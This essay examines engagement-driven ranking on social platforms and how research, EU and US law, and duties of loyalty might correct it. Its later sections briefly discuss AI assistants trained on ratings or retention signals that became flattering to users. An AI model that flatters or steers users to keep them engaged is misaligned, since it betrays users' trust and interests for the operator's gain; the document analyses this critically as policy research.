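Surveys have an advantage over clicks because the operator can survey a random sample of users, including people who never press a button. But answers are scarce, and predicting the missing ones is hard. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarises a workshop with staff from seven large platforms, five of which used surveys about individual items. At one platform, predicted and actual answers typically had a correlation of about 0.2, so the predictions explained only about 4% of the variation in the answers.

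The operator also chooses which question to ask users. *Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared three questions on a Meta platform: whether a video matched the user's interests, whether it was worth their time, and how likely they were to come back for more like it. A model using only behavioural data predicted with 78% accuracy who would return the next day. Adding answers to the third question raised accuracy to 83%, while adding answers to the other two made no significant difference. When Meta used predicted answers to the third question in its ranking for two weeks, "not interested" feedback fell by 2.6% and sessions per user rose by 0.03%.

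Users probably got somewhat better videos. But of the three questions, "was this video worth your time?" comes closest to measuring user welfare, and an operator that picks its survey by how well it predicts retention will discard that question. Someone who can't stop watching could truthfully say they were very likely to return. Meta chose hearts for its assistant in much the same way.

An operator can also abuse surveys more deliberately. Cunningham and colleagues note that an operator can try different wordings until it finds an innocuous question whose answers it can use to justify a controversial ranking change.

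### Waiting for the long-term result

Platforms typically test a new feature for a week or two before launching it. In a much longer test, Facebook removed some of its ranking's quality protections, such as those against clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month, these users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts. After two years, they were less active than everyone else.

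YouTube saw the same pattern when it demoted videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it was higher than in the comparison group. Cunningham and colleagues report that in both cases better content reduced engagement at first and increased it later.

These results offer the most hope that operators will correct themselves, because the short-term measure was a poor guide to the company's own interests. But a company can't wait two years to evaluate each of the hundreds of changes it makes, and the comparison group gets a worse product throughout the test. A long test also protects users only from harms that eventually drive them away.

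### Ranking for approval across divides

Bridging-based ranking favours content that people on both sides of a divide value. Suppose 30% of left-wing users and 2% of right-wing users would like one post, while 14% of each group would like another. If the groups are the same size, ranking by average approval puts the divisive post first, with 16% against 14%. Ranking by the lower of each post's two rates, a simple version of bridging-based ranking, puts the other post first. In a 2020 internal Facebook study, comments with politically diverse engagement tended to be of much higher quality.

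In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, the five alternative rankings together narrowed the gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and the other one by 1.5 points out of 100. That is about as much as the gap has grown in two and a half years in the United States. The best-performing bridging system, which promoted constructive posts and demoted outrage, reduced an index of polarisation by 0.042 standard deviations. Stray and colleagues found no evidence that it worsened users' experiences. The ranking that replaced political posts with ones likely to appeal to both parties had no significant effect on polarisation on its own, and people using it spent less time on X.

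The effects of bridging are small, and most of the benefit goes to society rather than to the individual user. A user who enjoys attacks on the other party may find the feed duller. Bridging can also bury a post that matters a lot to a minority but doesn't interest everyone else, such as a warning about discrimination. Someone also has to decide which divides to bridge, and a company could choose the ones that suit its own interests.

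### Mixing popular and niche items

A feed can serve minority tastes better by testing them early. Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar (2024), in *The Fault in Our Recommendations*, model a service that recommends two items per visit. Popular items are worth 1 to everyone. Niche items are worth −1 to most people but a great deal to a small share $p$, the fans, so that their average value is zero. Each item's value also varies at random, and the user picks the better item or leaves. If the two items have typical values $V_1$ and $V_2$, the chance that the user picks one of them is

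$$\frac{e^{V_1}+e^{V_2}}{1+e^{V_1}+e^{V_2}}$$

That is 84% for two popular items and, for someone who isn't a fan, 76% for one popular and one niche item. If fans are rare enough, a service that maximises engagement will therefore show only popular items and never learn who the fans are.

Besbes and colleagues propose first showing each user one niche item and one popular item. The service keeps this mix as long as the user's choices make them seem at least as likely to be a fan of the niche item as they did at the start. After that, it switches to two popular items. When fans are very rare, a single visit on which the user doesn't pick the niche item is enough to end the trial. Users who aren't fans pick it only 9% of the time, so their trial lasts about 1.1 visits on average.

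The table compares this policy with showing only popular items, when fans are very rare. A higher discount factor means a more patient service.

| Discount factor | Engagement | User utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10.6% | +29.3% |
| 0.9 | −1.2% | +51.1% |
| 0.99 | −0.12% | +53.4% |
| 0.999 | −0.011% | +53.7% |

A patient service gets nearly the best possible utility and engagement together, because it gives something up only once, during the trial, while fans benefit on every later visit. The popular item stays available, so the service, unlike the restaurant app, doesn't need to persuade anyone to explore. By the model's formulas, a service with a discount factor of 0.99 would even gain engagement if more than about 0.6% of users were fans.

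The gain of over 50% depends on an extreme assumption. If 1% of users are fans, a niche item has to be worth 99 to each of them to keep the average at zero. Each fan then gains about 97 per visit, and everyone else loses about 0.5 in total. Besbes and colleagues also used less extreme distributions of value to simulate a service that starts with no information about users' tastes. It shows both types of item for a fixed number of visits, then only the type the user picked more often. When few people loved niche items, a patient service still raised utility substantially while reducing engagement very little.

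Engagement is a misleading measure in this model because it records that someone chose an item but not how much they valued it. The model's users have no self-control problems, but if some did and the niche item were online gambling, the same policy would efficiently find the people who can't resist it.

### Limits on trials

The trial of niche items stops separately for each user. When an operator tests a new version of a whole feed, it could instead decide in advance how much worse off users may become. It would ask a random sample of users whether they were glad of what they saw, and end the whole test if too many said no.

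Suppose a new version cuts the share of recommendations that users are glad of from 50% to 40%. By the formula in the section on detection, a test needs about 385 answers per version to detect the drop. If the operator asks users after one interaction in 1,000, it will serve the worse version about 385,000 times before it has enough answers. Limiting the trial to 1% of users doesn't reduce that number, because answers then come in more slowly. Asking ten times as often cuts it to 38,500. Asking more often is therefore the easiest way to protect users, although too many questions would annoy them.

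An operator that checks the results every hour also needs a stricter threshold than one that checks once, or chance alone will eventually trigger the rule. The choice of metric matters more. A rule that stopped trials whenever watch time fell would have ended YouTube's demotion of tabloid videos after three weeks, while Facebook's weaker protections would have passed a one-month check. A limit on the average does little for a small group that suffers badly, so the operator could cap how often any one person gets an untested version.

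Operators could also experiment only on volunteers. Everyone in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge gave informed consent, which shows that a large opt-in trial of feeds is possible. However, of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for at least a week and completed a survey, and the final survey got only 3,739 responses. About 62% of the sample were Democrats or leaned Democratic. Volunteers for a company's own tests would probably be unrepresentative too, and might be especially loyal to the company. Few shoppers would volunteer for a test of whether they would pay more for eggs, which is a good reason to ask for their consent first.

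### Buttons that few people press

Most of the platforms at the 2024 workshop said that less than a tenth of their users actively used controls other than following accounts. Research on Twitter estimated that between 1% and 10% of users opted out of the ranked feed. In a Meta test, only 0.72% of people chose to hide like counts on posts, but when Meta hid the counts by default, 35% left them hidden. A protective setting that is off by default therefore protects very few users. One platform found that prompts and more visible buttons could increase use up to tenfold.

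A few people's choices can improve the feed for everyone. Facebook trained a model on signals such as clicks on the small X that dismisses a post, to predict which posts other people would dislike. Adding these predictions to the ranking raised scores on the "worth your time" survey by 3.3% and reduced viral inflammatory content by 8% to 10%. But groups can organise to dismiss or report posts they want to bury, so some platforms limit how much such signals count.

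Users can't always tell whether a button does what it appears to do. In earlier studies, TikTok users complained that pressing "Not Interested" didn't stop similar videos, including potentially harmful ones. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026), an audit of TikTok's mobile app using simulated accounts, warns that a control can have a detectable effect and still do less than users expect.

Language models could let people describe the feed they want in their own words. The workshop participants liked the idea but doubted that people who rarely press a button to adjust their feed would write whole sentences to do it.

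A control could also switch on a system that encourages people to stop using the platform. Livella and colleagues propose pairing two recommenders with opposite goals. The first gains a point when a simulated user accepts a recommendation and loses a point when the user rejects it. The second gains a point when the user avoids content and loses a point for prolonged use.

When each of the two recommenders learned only from its own interactions, addiction fell, but many users eventually left the platform. When both learned from every interaction, more users alternated between social media and healthier activities. Livella and colleagues report that this second design reduced addictive behaviour without sacrificing engagement, compared with an aggressive system that only maximised engagement. The result comes entirely from simulated users with simple tastes. The operator of a real platform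 would also control both recommenders, and could weaken the one that sends people away as soon as it cost the operator money.

### Software that answers to the user

In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) propose taking the final choice away from the operator. They distinguish a representative, who acts for one side as a lawyer does, from a go-between, who deals with both sides and may profit at their expense. They expect most AI agents to be go-betweens by default, because the big platforms already have the users, data and money. An "agent advocate" would act only for its user. It could combine several social media feeds, block tracking or compare shops, and would make it easier to switch services.

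In *The Next Paradigm Is User-Centric Agent, Not Platform-Centric Service*, Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026) describe a design in which an agent on the user's phone keeps private information, such as the user's calendar and budget, and sends a shop or booking site only what it needs. The site returns several options with reasons, and the agent checks them against the user's limits, re-ranks them and chooses one. The site still decides which options to send, so the agent can correct a biased order but can't choose a product the site leaves out. The agent also has to be competent, because even an agent with no conflict of interest can be misled by a sponsored slot, as happened in the simulated shops.

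An agent could also control what the platform learns. *Learning with Conflicts of Interest* (Aryal, Termehchy and colleagues, 2026) models a user who can alter the data they share with a system whose interests differ from theirs. The system accounts for these alterations when it interprets the data.

Suppose a shop wants to show each customer products at a price level $s$, between 0 and 1, which depends on tastes that only the customer knows. The customer would prefer a lower level, $s-b$. If the shop believed customers' exact reports, they would all understate $s$, so the shop learns to discount what they say. Customers can still be credible if their reports are vaguer. With $b=0.1$, they can credibly say whether $s$ is below or above 0.7, and the shop responds with the middle of that range, 0.35 or 0.85. A customer with $s=0.7$ wants 0.6, which is equally far from both, so nobody gains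 by lying.

If all values of $s$ are equally likely, the number of different messages that can survive is the largest whole number $n$ for which $2b\,n(n-1)<1$.

| Conflict ($b$) | Messages that can survive |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | 5 |
| 0.05 | 3 |
| 0.10 | 2 |
| 0.25 or more | 1, which tells the shop nothing |

Altering their data helps users only when their interests still overlap enough with the platform's. Under certain conditions, a customer can accurately reveal information on which those interests align, such as shoe size and favourite colour, and be vague only about their budget.

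Aryal and colleagues tested their method on four datasets about credit, loans, school admissions and the census, with two types of model. Users gained on average in all eight combinations, although several gains were small compared with how much they varied between trials. The tests compared these users with a user whose data the system ignores, so they don't show that users do better by altering their data than by reporting it honestly. When the researchers added noise to the learning process, the method usually left users worse off on the census data. The method also assumes that users know the system's objective, which they often can't find out. Most people would need an agent to apply the method for them, if only because the calculations are hard.

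### Who pays for the agent, and will platforms let it in?

Platforms have good reasons to keep such agents out. If an agent reads a feed for its user, the user doesn't see the adverts, and an agent that compares shops weakens each shop's control over what customers see first. Kapoor and colleagues expect platforms to restrict agent advocates however they can, and think regulators will have to prevent this. They also suggest that agents could make small payments for individual articles or videos, which would replace some of the lost advertising revenue.

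Zhang and colleagues instead propose that platforms give agents access to their stock and booking systems in return for customers who are ready to buy, and that the two sides share the revenue. This might persuade platforms to cooperate, but it could also recreate the original problem, because a company that supplies an agent and gets a share of each sale has the same reason to steer users as the headphone shop did.

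A subscription would avoid commissions, but people who get a platform's assistant free may not want to pay for another. Phone makers could include an agent in the price of a phone, but those with their own app stores would have interests of their own. Two of the researchers behind Zhang and colleagues' proposal work for Huawei, a phone maker. Kapoor and colleagues want governments to support public AI models and affordable computing power so that small companies can build agents without depending on the platforms. They acknowledge that these companies could later change direction too, and that earlier attempts to decentralise the internet often failed. Zhang and colleagues recommend letting users take their agent's memory to another supplier, which would at least make it easier to leave an agent that puts other interests ahead of theirs.

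### When an operator will adopt the correction

*Engagement vs. Commitment* (2026) shows that an operator's incentives depend heavily on how it earns money. On a subscription news site, emotionally polarising coverage led readers to open more articles per visit, but not to spend longer on each article or return on more days. It didn't bring in more subscribers, and around an election it reduced new subscriptions and sped up cancellations. Once it knows this, a publisher that relies on subscriptions has good reason to stop rewarding those clicks, but one that sells adverts by the page could respond to the same findings by publishing more polarising stories.

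Better design alone can correct a measurement error when the correction also helps the company, as with Facebook's clickbait protections and its Reels survey. An operator that profits from the gap between what its system optimizes and what serves users can build every safeguard described here and still have little reason to use them.

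## What can law and duties of loyalty achieve?

A headphone shop that earns $10 on a worse pair and $5 on a better one has a reason to steer customers toward the worse pair. A law could make the shop explain how it ranks headphones. Careful customers would benefit, but the shop would still earn twice as much on the worse pair. To weaken that incentive, the law would have to ban rankings that favor the worse pair and enforce the ban, or take away the extra profit. Most rules in force require platform operators only to provide explanations, choices and risk reports, but in 2026 some regulators and juries went further.

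### What the EU requires of recommender systems

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the European Union's main law on online platforms. Article 27 requires all but the smallest platforms to set out the main parameters of their recommender systems, why those parameters matter and how users can change them. Article 38 requires the largest platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender system that doesn't rely on profiling, the use of personal data to predict what someone will like. Articles 34 and 35 require the same platforms to assess at least once a year whether their design creates serious risks, including risks to mental wellbeing, and to reduce any they find.

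Article 27 doesn't require platforms to publish numerical weights. A user could read that a feed considers likes and replies without learning that a reply counts ten times as much as a like, as it did on X in August 2026. Publishing the weights also wouldn't make replies less valuable to the company.

A chronological feed satisfies Article 38 of the EU's Digital Services Act, but so would a list of the posts that hold most people's attention, because it needs no personal data. Such a list could still favour provocative posts. Even a good alternative has little effect on the operator if hardly anyone chooses it, and few people on Twitter opted out of the ranked feed.

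The risk duties are the most demanding because a platform may have to change its ranking to comply, but each platform writes its own assessment. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) examines how TikTok assessed the risk that seeing many similar videos may harm people even if each video is harmless alone. TikTok rated this risk as part of a broad category that also covers long sessions and social comparison. It rated the category "Medium-High" before its safeguards and "Medium" after them.

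TikTok's main safeguard is a model that spreads similar videos out. The company supported the lower rating by citing how many videos it had removed for breaking its rules on subjects such as self-harm. But the model deals with videos that don't break the rules, so counting removals can't show whether it works. Isola argues that the right test is how often, and for how long, people still get harmful runs of similar videos.

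### The Commission's cases against TikTok and Meta

The European Commission, which enforces these duties on the largest platforms, issued three preliminary findings in 2026 that concern how feeds hold people's attention.

| Date | Service | Alleged problem | Company's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 February | TikTok | Infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommendations | Rejected the findings and promised to fight them |
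| 10 July | Facebook and Instagram | The same four features | Disagreed and pointed to its protections for teenagers |
| 6 November | TikTok's For You feed | Repeated recommendations of similar, potentially harmful videos | No immediate comment |

In February, the Commission also found that TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how often people open the app and how long minors spend on it at night, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless", as Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*.

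The July case makes similar allegations against Meta. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026) says that users can easily dismiss Meta's time-management tools, and that its parental controls work only for parents with enough skill and time. The Commission wants Meta to turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, add effective breaks and make its recommender system "less engagement-oriented".

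Meta replied that the Commission's findings overlook its Teen Accounts, which let parents block Instagram at night and limit use to 15 minutes a day, according to Egypt Independent. The Commission also criticized time-management tools that are on by default for teenagers.

The November case goes furthest. Officials told journalists that it was the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommendations (Martin, 2026, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*). Investigators obtained internal documents and analysed about 20,000 videos with the help of psychologists and psychiatrists. They deliberately chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules, so the case is about the sequence of videos rather than any single video.

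The Commission found that refreshing the feed helps only briefly and that pressing "not interested" stops working after a while. It wants TikTok to rely on what users say they want rather than on signals such as viewing time. This would change what the feed maximises, but TikTok would still earn more when people watched for longer, so it would have a reason to pick the survey question that best predicts viewing time, much as Meta preferred the question that best predicted return visits.

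All three findings are preliminary. The companies can examine the evidence and reply before the Commission decides whether to fine them up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover.

### Is there a legal and scientific basis?

The law firm Slaughter and May objects that the DSA neither defines nor prohibits addictive design, and asks whether the Commission can force a redesign on such a vague basis. Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) also calls the legal basis of the Meta case contestable. The Commission has a good textual argument, since Article 35 lists changes to recommender systems among the ways to reduce risk. But the Act sets no threshold for excessive engagement, and a court may eventually have to decide whether a platform could have known what it had to change.

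The think tank ITIF (2026) argues that social media addiction is not a recognised disorder, that no clinical evidence shows these features cause addiction, and that a ban on designs that lead to "excessive" use might cover books and television. The dispute over the word "addiction" matters less than it seems, because people can use an app more than they want to without having a disorder. Many participants in the experiment by Allcott and colleagues limited their own use without being paid to. ITIF's objection about individual features is harder to answer, because that experiment didn't isolate the effects of autoplay or infinite scroll.

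The Joint Research Centre's *Addictive online design* (2026), a review by the European Commission's scientists, covers how well different policy measures work, including gaps and points of debate in the evidence. Meta's test of hidden like counts suggests that far more people use a protective setting when it is on by default. On that evidence, turning autoplay off by default would affect far more people than adding another reminder to take a break. The test didn't address whether those people would be better off.

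### Can a fine outweigh the profit?

Suppose an addictive design adds 3% to a platform's revenue in the EU, and the EU brings in a quarter of its worldwide revenue. The design then earns the platform 0.75% of its worldwide revenue each year, or 2.25% over three years. The expected cost of a fine at the 6% cap would exceed that three-year gain if the platform put the chance of a fine above 37.5%. A 2% fine would be smaller than the gain even if the platform were certain to receive it.

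The longer a case takes, the more the company gains from the design. The Commission opened its case against Meta in May 2024 and took 26 months to reach preliminary findings. After a final decision, though, it can charge a company that doesn't comply up to 5% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day of delay. That maximum is more than six times what the design earns a day in this example, so the threat of daily penalties should be a much stronger incentive to comply than the original fine.

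On 3 December 2026, the Commission applied the same risk duties to advertising. *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026) says that Facebook and Instagram showed millions of scam adverts, which appeared billions of times. The Commission wants Meta to verify its advertisers' identities, among other changes. Meta sells the advertising space, so excluding scammers would directly reduce the income it earns from harming users. Meta can still contest these findings too.

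### New EU proposals

Two proposed EU laws, the Digital Fairness Act and the KIDS Act, would give the Commission a firmer basis for such cases. They are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions (Fernandes and Palumbo, *From Buzzword to Legal Category*, 2026). According to Isola, the Digital Fairness Act may require companies to give people effective controls for turning off features such as autoplay and infinite scroll. The KIDS Act would stop platforms from relying solely on engagement signals when they recommend content to children.

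A rule against relying "solely" on engagement could leave some rankings unchanged, because a platform could comply by giving another measure a small weight. Suppose a tempting video scores 0.8 for predicted watch time and 0.2 for a child's predicted answer to a survey, while a useful one scores 0.6 and 0.9. A feed that ranks by watch time alone puts the tempting video first. If the feed uses a weighted average of the two scores, the useful video comes first only when the survey has more than about 22% of the weight. A platform that gave the survey 10% would no longer rely solely on engagement, but it would still put the tempting video first.

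### What the Digital Markets Act leaves free

The EU's Digital Markets Act applies to "gatekeepers", very large platforms that businesses depend on to reach their customers. A gatekeeper may not rank its own products above similar ones from other companies, and its conditions for ranking must be transparent, fair and non-discriminatory. It must also let businesses tell customers about cheaper offers elsewhere. Fines can reach 10% of worldwide turnover, or 20% for repeated breaches.

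Suppose a marketplace makes $4 on a pack of its own batteries and $1 in commission on a rival's equally good pack. The ban stops it from putting its own pack first to earn the extra $3. But if the rival makes $2 a pack, the marketplace can charge it up to $2 a pack for a sponsored place, earning up to $3 including the commission. The rival gets a fairer chance, but the brand shoppers see still depends on who pays the marketplace.

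The Act is less clear about the headphone shop. If outside companies make both pairs, the shop doesn't favour its own product when it lists the pair with the higher commission first. A regulator could argue that such a ranking isn't "fair", but the word may refer only to how the shop treats sellers. The ban on self-preferencing doesn't stop a feed from maximising watch time or an assistant from flattering its users.

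### The Los Angeles verdict

In the United States, the strongest challenge to engagement-driven design has come from private lawsuits. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harm to a young woman who had used their services since childhood. It awarded her $3 million in compensation, 70% of it from Meta, and another $3 million in punitive damages. Both companies said they would appeal. A second US jury found against Meta that year.

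Platforms usually have two strong defences in such cases. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects them from liability as publishers of what their users post, and the First Amendment protects their own editorial choices. The woman's lawyers therefore argued that the companies had negligently designed features such as infinite scroll and autoplay, and had failed to warn users of the dangers. On this theory, the harm comes from how an app delivers posts, whatever the posts contain. Judge Carolyn Kuhl let the claim go to trial on that basis.

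Design and content are hard to separate, because an endless feed holds people's attention only if its videos interest them. In parallel federal litigation, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers ruled in 2023 that claims about poor parental controls could proceed, but that Section 230 blocked product-defect claims about endless feeds and algorithms that promote addictive engagement. Higher courts will have to decide how far the design theory reaches.

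Damages directly reduce what an operator gains from a harmful design. Meta's share of the Los Angeles award is $4.2 million, which is about 11 minutes of its 2025 revenue of roughly $200 billion. A thousand similar awards would cost it $4.2 billion, or about 2% of a year's revenue. Thousands of people have brought claims, so the threat to Meta depends on how many of them win.

A plaintiff must also prove that the design caused a serious injury. Someone who loses 16 minutes a day to a feed therefore has no negligence claim, even if millions of people lose the same amount.

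### Feed laws and the right to opt out

California and New York have passed laws against giving children an "addictive feed" without a parent's consent. Both laws define such a feed mainly by its use of data about the user, not by what it maximises. A feed that ranked videos by a child's own survey answers would probably count as addictive, while one that showed every child the videos with the longest average watch time probably wouldn't. The laws make personalisation less profitable, but an operator can still pursue engagement by other means.

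NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, challenged California's law as a violation of free speech. In September 2025, a federal appeals court let most of the law stand for the time being, though it blocked a rule about like counts. Meta, Google and TikTok then brought their own cases.

These disputes depend partly on a question that the Supreme Court left open in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). The court treated a feed as protected speech when the company applies its own standards about what to show, but it expressly did not decide whether feeds that respond only to users' behaviour are also protected. A company that only maximises engagement may therefore have a weaker free speech claim than one that promotes posts it considers worthwhile. If courts follow this reasoning, the First Amendment would limit legal intervention least where feeds are likely to depart most from users' interests.

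Australia has proposed giving everyone the right to turn off recommendation algorithms. Under its "my feed, my way" plan, people could choose a feed of updates from friends, family and pages they follow, according to eNCA's *Amusing or addictive?* (2026). Platforms would also have to protect under-18s from pornography, bullying and content that encourages eating disorders. eNCA also cites a 2025 survey of more than 6,000 people in six countries, in which only a fifth wanted to turn personalised recommendations off.

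Actual use would probably be lower still. If 5% of users switched and each spent a quarter less time on the platform, total time would fall by only 1.25%, so the operator would have little reason to improve the default feed. The right could still help the people who use it, and unlike leaving the platform, it would let them stay in touch with their friends.

### A duty of loyalty

Doctors and lawyers know more than their clients and could easily take advantage of them, so the law makes these professionals fiduciaries, who must put their clients' interests ahead of their own. Jack Balkin argued in *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016) that online companies should owe similar duties to their users, who hand over sensitive information and can't see what happens to it. A state can forbid doctors to sell patients' secrets without violating the doctors' freedom of speech, and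 Balkin argues that it could restrict what these companies do with personal data for the same reason.

Under Balkin's proposal, a company's main obligation would be not to invite trust and then betray it. The proposal wouldn't ban advertising or hold a search engine to all the duties of a doctor. In an article with Jonathan Zittrain, Balkin gave the example of a map app that sends a driver past a pancake restaurant because the restaurant paid for it, while presenting the route as the best one to the airport.

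Lina Khan and David Pozen responded in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019) that directors already owe loyalty to the company's shareholders. If a company earns its money by holding people's attention, its directors can't fully serve both shareholders and users. Balkin replied that directors must obey the law while they pursue profit, so a legal duty to users would limit what they may do for shareholders, as pollution and wage laws do.

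That answers the objection from company law but leaves a practical problem. A duty of loyalty achieves little if it allows a company to go on maximising watch time. If it forbids this, it outlaws a business model, which a legislature could do more clearly with a direct ban. Khan and Pozen also feared that calling companies fiduciaries would distract from stronger measures.

### Loyalty and AI assistants

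Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, makes a narrower proposal that covers AI assistants but not platforms in general. An assistant that offers advice or companionship presents itself as acting for the user and invites reliance. In Lange's view, its developer therefore takes on a duty, regardless of the terms of service. The duty would cover companion apps, as well as general-purpose assistants that people use for months, but not a tool used for a single session. Lange leaves open how to treat models that people run on their own computers.

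The proposal treats a conflict of interest as a breach even if nobody suffers harm. A trustee who puts trust money into a business she profits from has broken her duty even if the investment succeeds, because the trust can't rely on a judgement made under that conflict. This would remove the need to prove harm, which is the hardest step in a lawsuit. A user might need years to show that an assistant's advice had become slightly worse, whereas an investigator could find company documents showing that the assistant was trained to bring people back. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, bans manipulative AI only where it causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

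| What the developer trains the assistant on | Lange's view |
|---|---|
| Signals that track benefit to the user | No conflict |
| Satisfaction ratings | A poor proxy, so relying on it may be careless; disloyal if the developer knows of a fault and leaves it because a fix would cost engagement |
| Engagement tied to retention or revenue | A conflict of interest |

By this test, OpenAI's use of thumbs-up ratings was at first a question of care. OpenAI would have been disloyal if it had kept a version it knew was flattering because people returned to it more often. Meta chose hearts partly because they were linked to retention, and that choice falls somewhere between the last two rows.

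A developer must eliminate such a conflict if it can. If it can't, it must keep the conflict from influencing its decisions or, failing that, end the activity. Lange recommends that developers shield their decisions by separating the teams responsible for engagement from those that design the assistant's behaviour, keeping records of decisions and letting independent reviewers examine the training. A financial adviser's commission is distinct from the advice, but an assistant's training may directly maximise engagement. In that case, separating the teams won't help if the training reward stays the same.

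Lange's duty of care would also require developers to look for harm that builds up slowly across many conversations. A developer that could detect such harm and chose not to would be in breach. The duty would therefore cover operators that measure only engagement and so have no evidence of harm for anyone to request. It would also require them to monitor users more closely, which Lange acknowledges is in tension with privacy.

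These duties can conflict. Lange imagines a developer that makes its assistant disagree with users more often because it thinks this is good for them. Even if the developer announces the change and loses money by it, the change may breach a duty of good faith, since users never agreed to let the developer decide how they should use the assistant. Removing flattery could therefore require a special justification and perhaps a setting that restores it. Lange makes exceptions for legal requirements and genuine safety reasons, but developers and users will disagree about which changes qualify.

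The proposal guides how companies organise themselves but gives users no remedy in court, so by itself it doesn't change what an operator earns. Trust law has a remedy that would change this, because courts can make a disloyal fiduciary hand over the profit. In *Boardman v Phipps* (1966), Britain's House of Lords ordered a trust's solicitor to hand over his profit even though the trust had also made money.

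In the headphone shop example, whether the remedy deters steering depends on how much money the shop has to give up. If it lost only the extra $5 when caught, it would still expect to earn more than the honest $5 unless detection were certain. If it lost the whole $10, it would expect to earn less from steering than from honest advice once the chance of detection passed 50%. A duty of loyalty that doesn't require proof of harm makes a breach easier to prove, but someone still has to detect the breach.

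### Rules for experiments on users

US federal rules on human research generally require informed consent and independent review, but they mainly cover federally funded research and don't usually apply to a company testing its own product. In 2019, Senators Mark Warner and Deb Fischer proposed the DETOUR Act, which would have required large platforms to get informed consent before dividing users into groups for behavioural experiments. It would also have required them to have independent review boards and to tell users and the public, at least every 90 days, about experiments meant to increase engagement. Neither that bill nor the versions reintroduced in 2021 and 2023 became law.

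Such a board might have examined, for example, an experiment at TikTok. The company had changed its feed to reduce repeated exposure to harmful subjects, but withheld the change from a control group of about 10% of its users, according to an internal review that Bloomberg obtained and Martin describes. Chase Nasca, who died by suicide in February 2022 at age 16, was in the control group. TikTok had shown him a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. His case doesn't show that the change would have prevented his death, but the board could have asked whether children should be in the control group at all, and how much evidence of a benefit TikTok needed before it gave everyone the change.

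Companies also use control groups to learn whether a safeguard works. If the law made experiments difficult but didn't regulate product launches, a cautious company might stop testing safeguards, and a cynical one could withhold a safeguard from everyone without consent. Publishing the purpose of each test would reveal what the operator was trying to maximise but wouldn't make it change that goal. If lawmakers extended a duty of loyalty to feeds, it would apply to launches as well as tests, because it concerns the operator's reasons for choosing a design.
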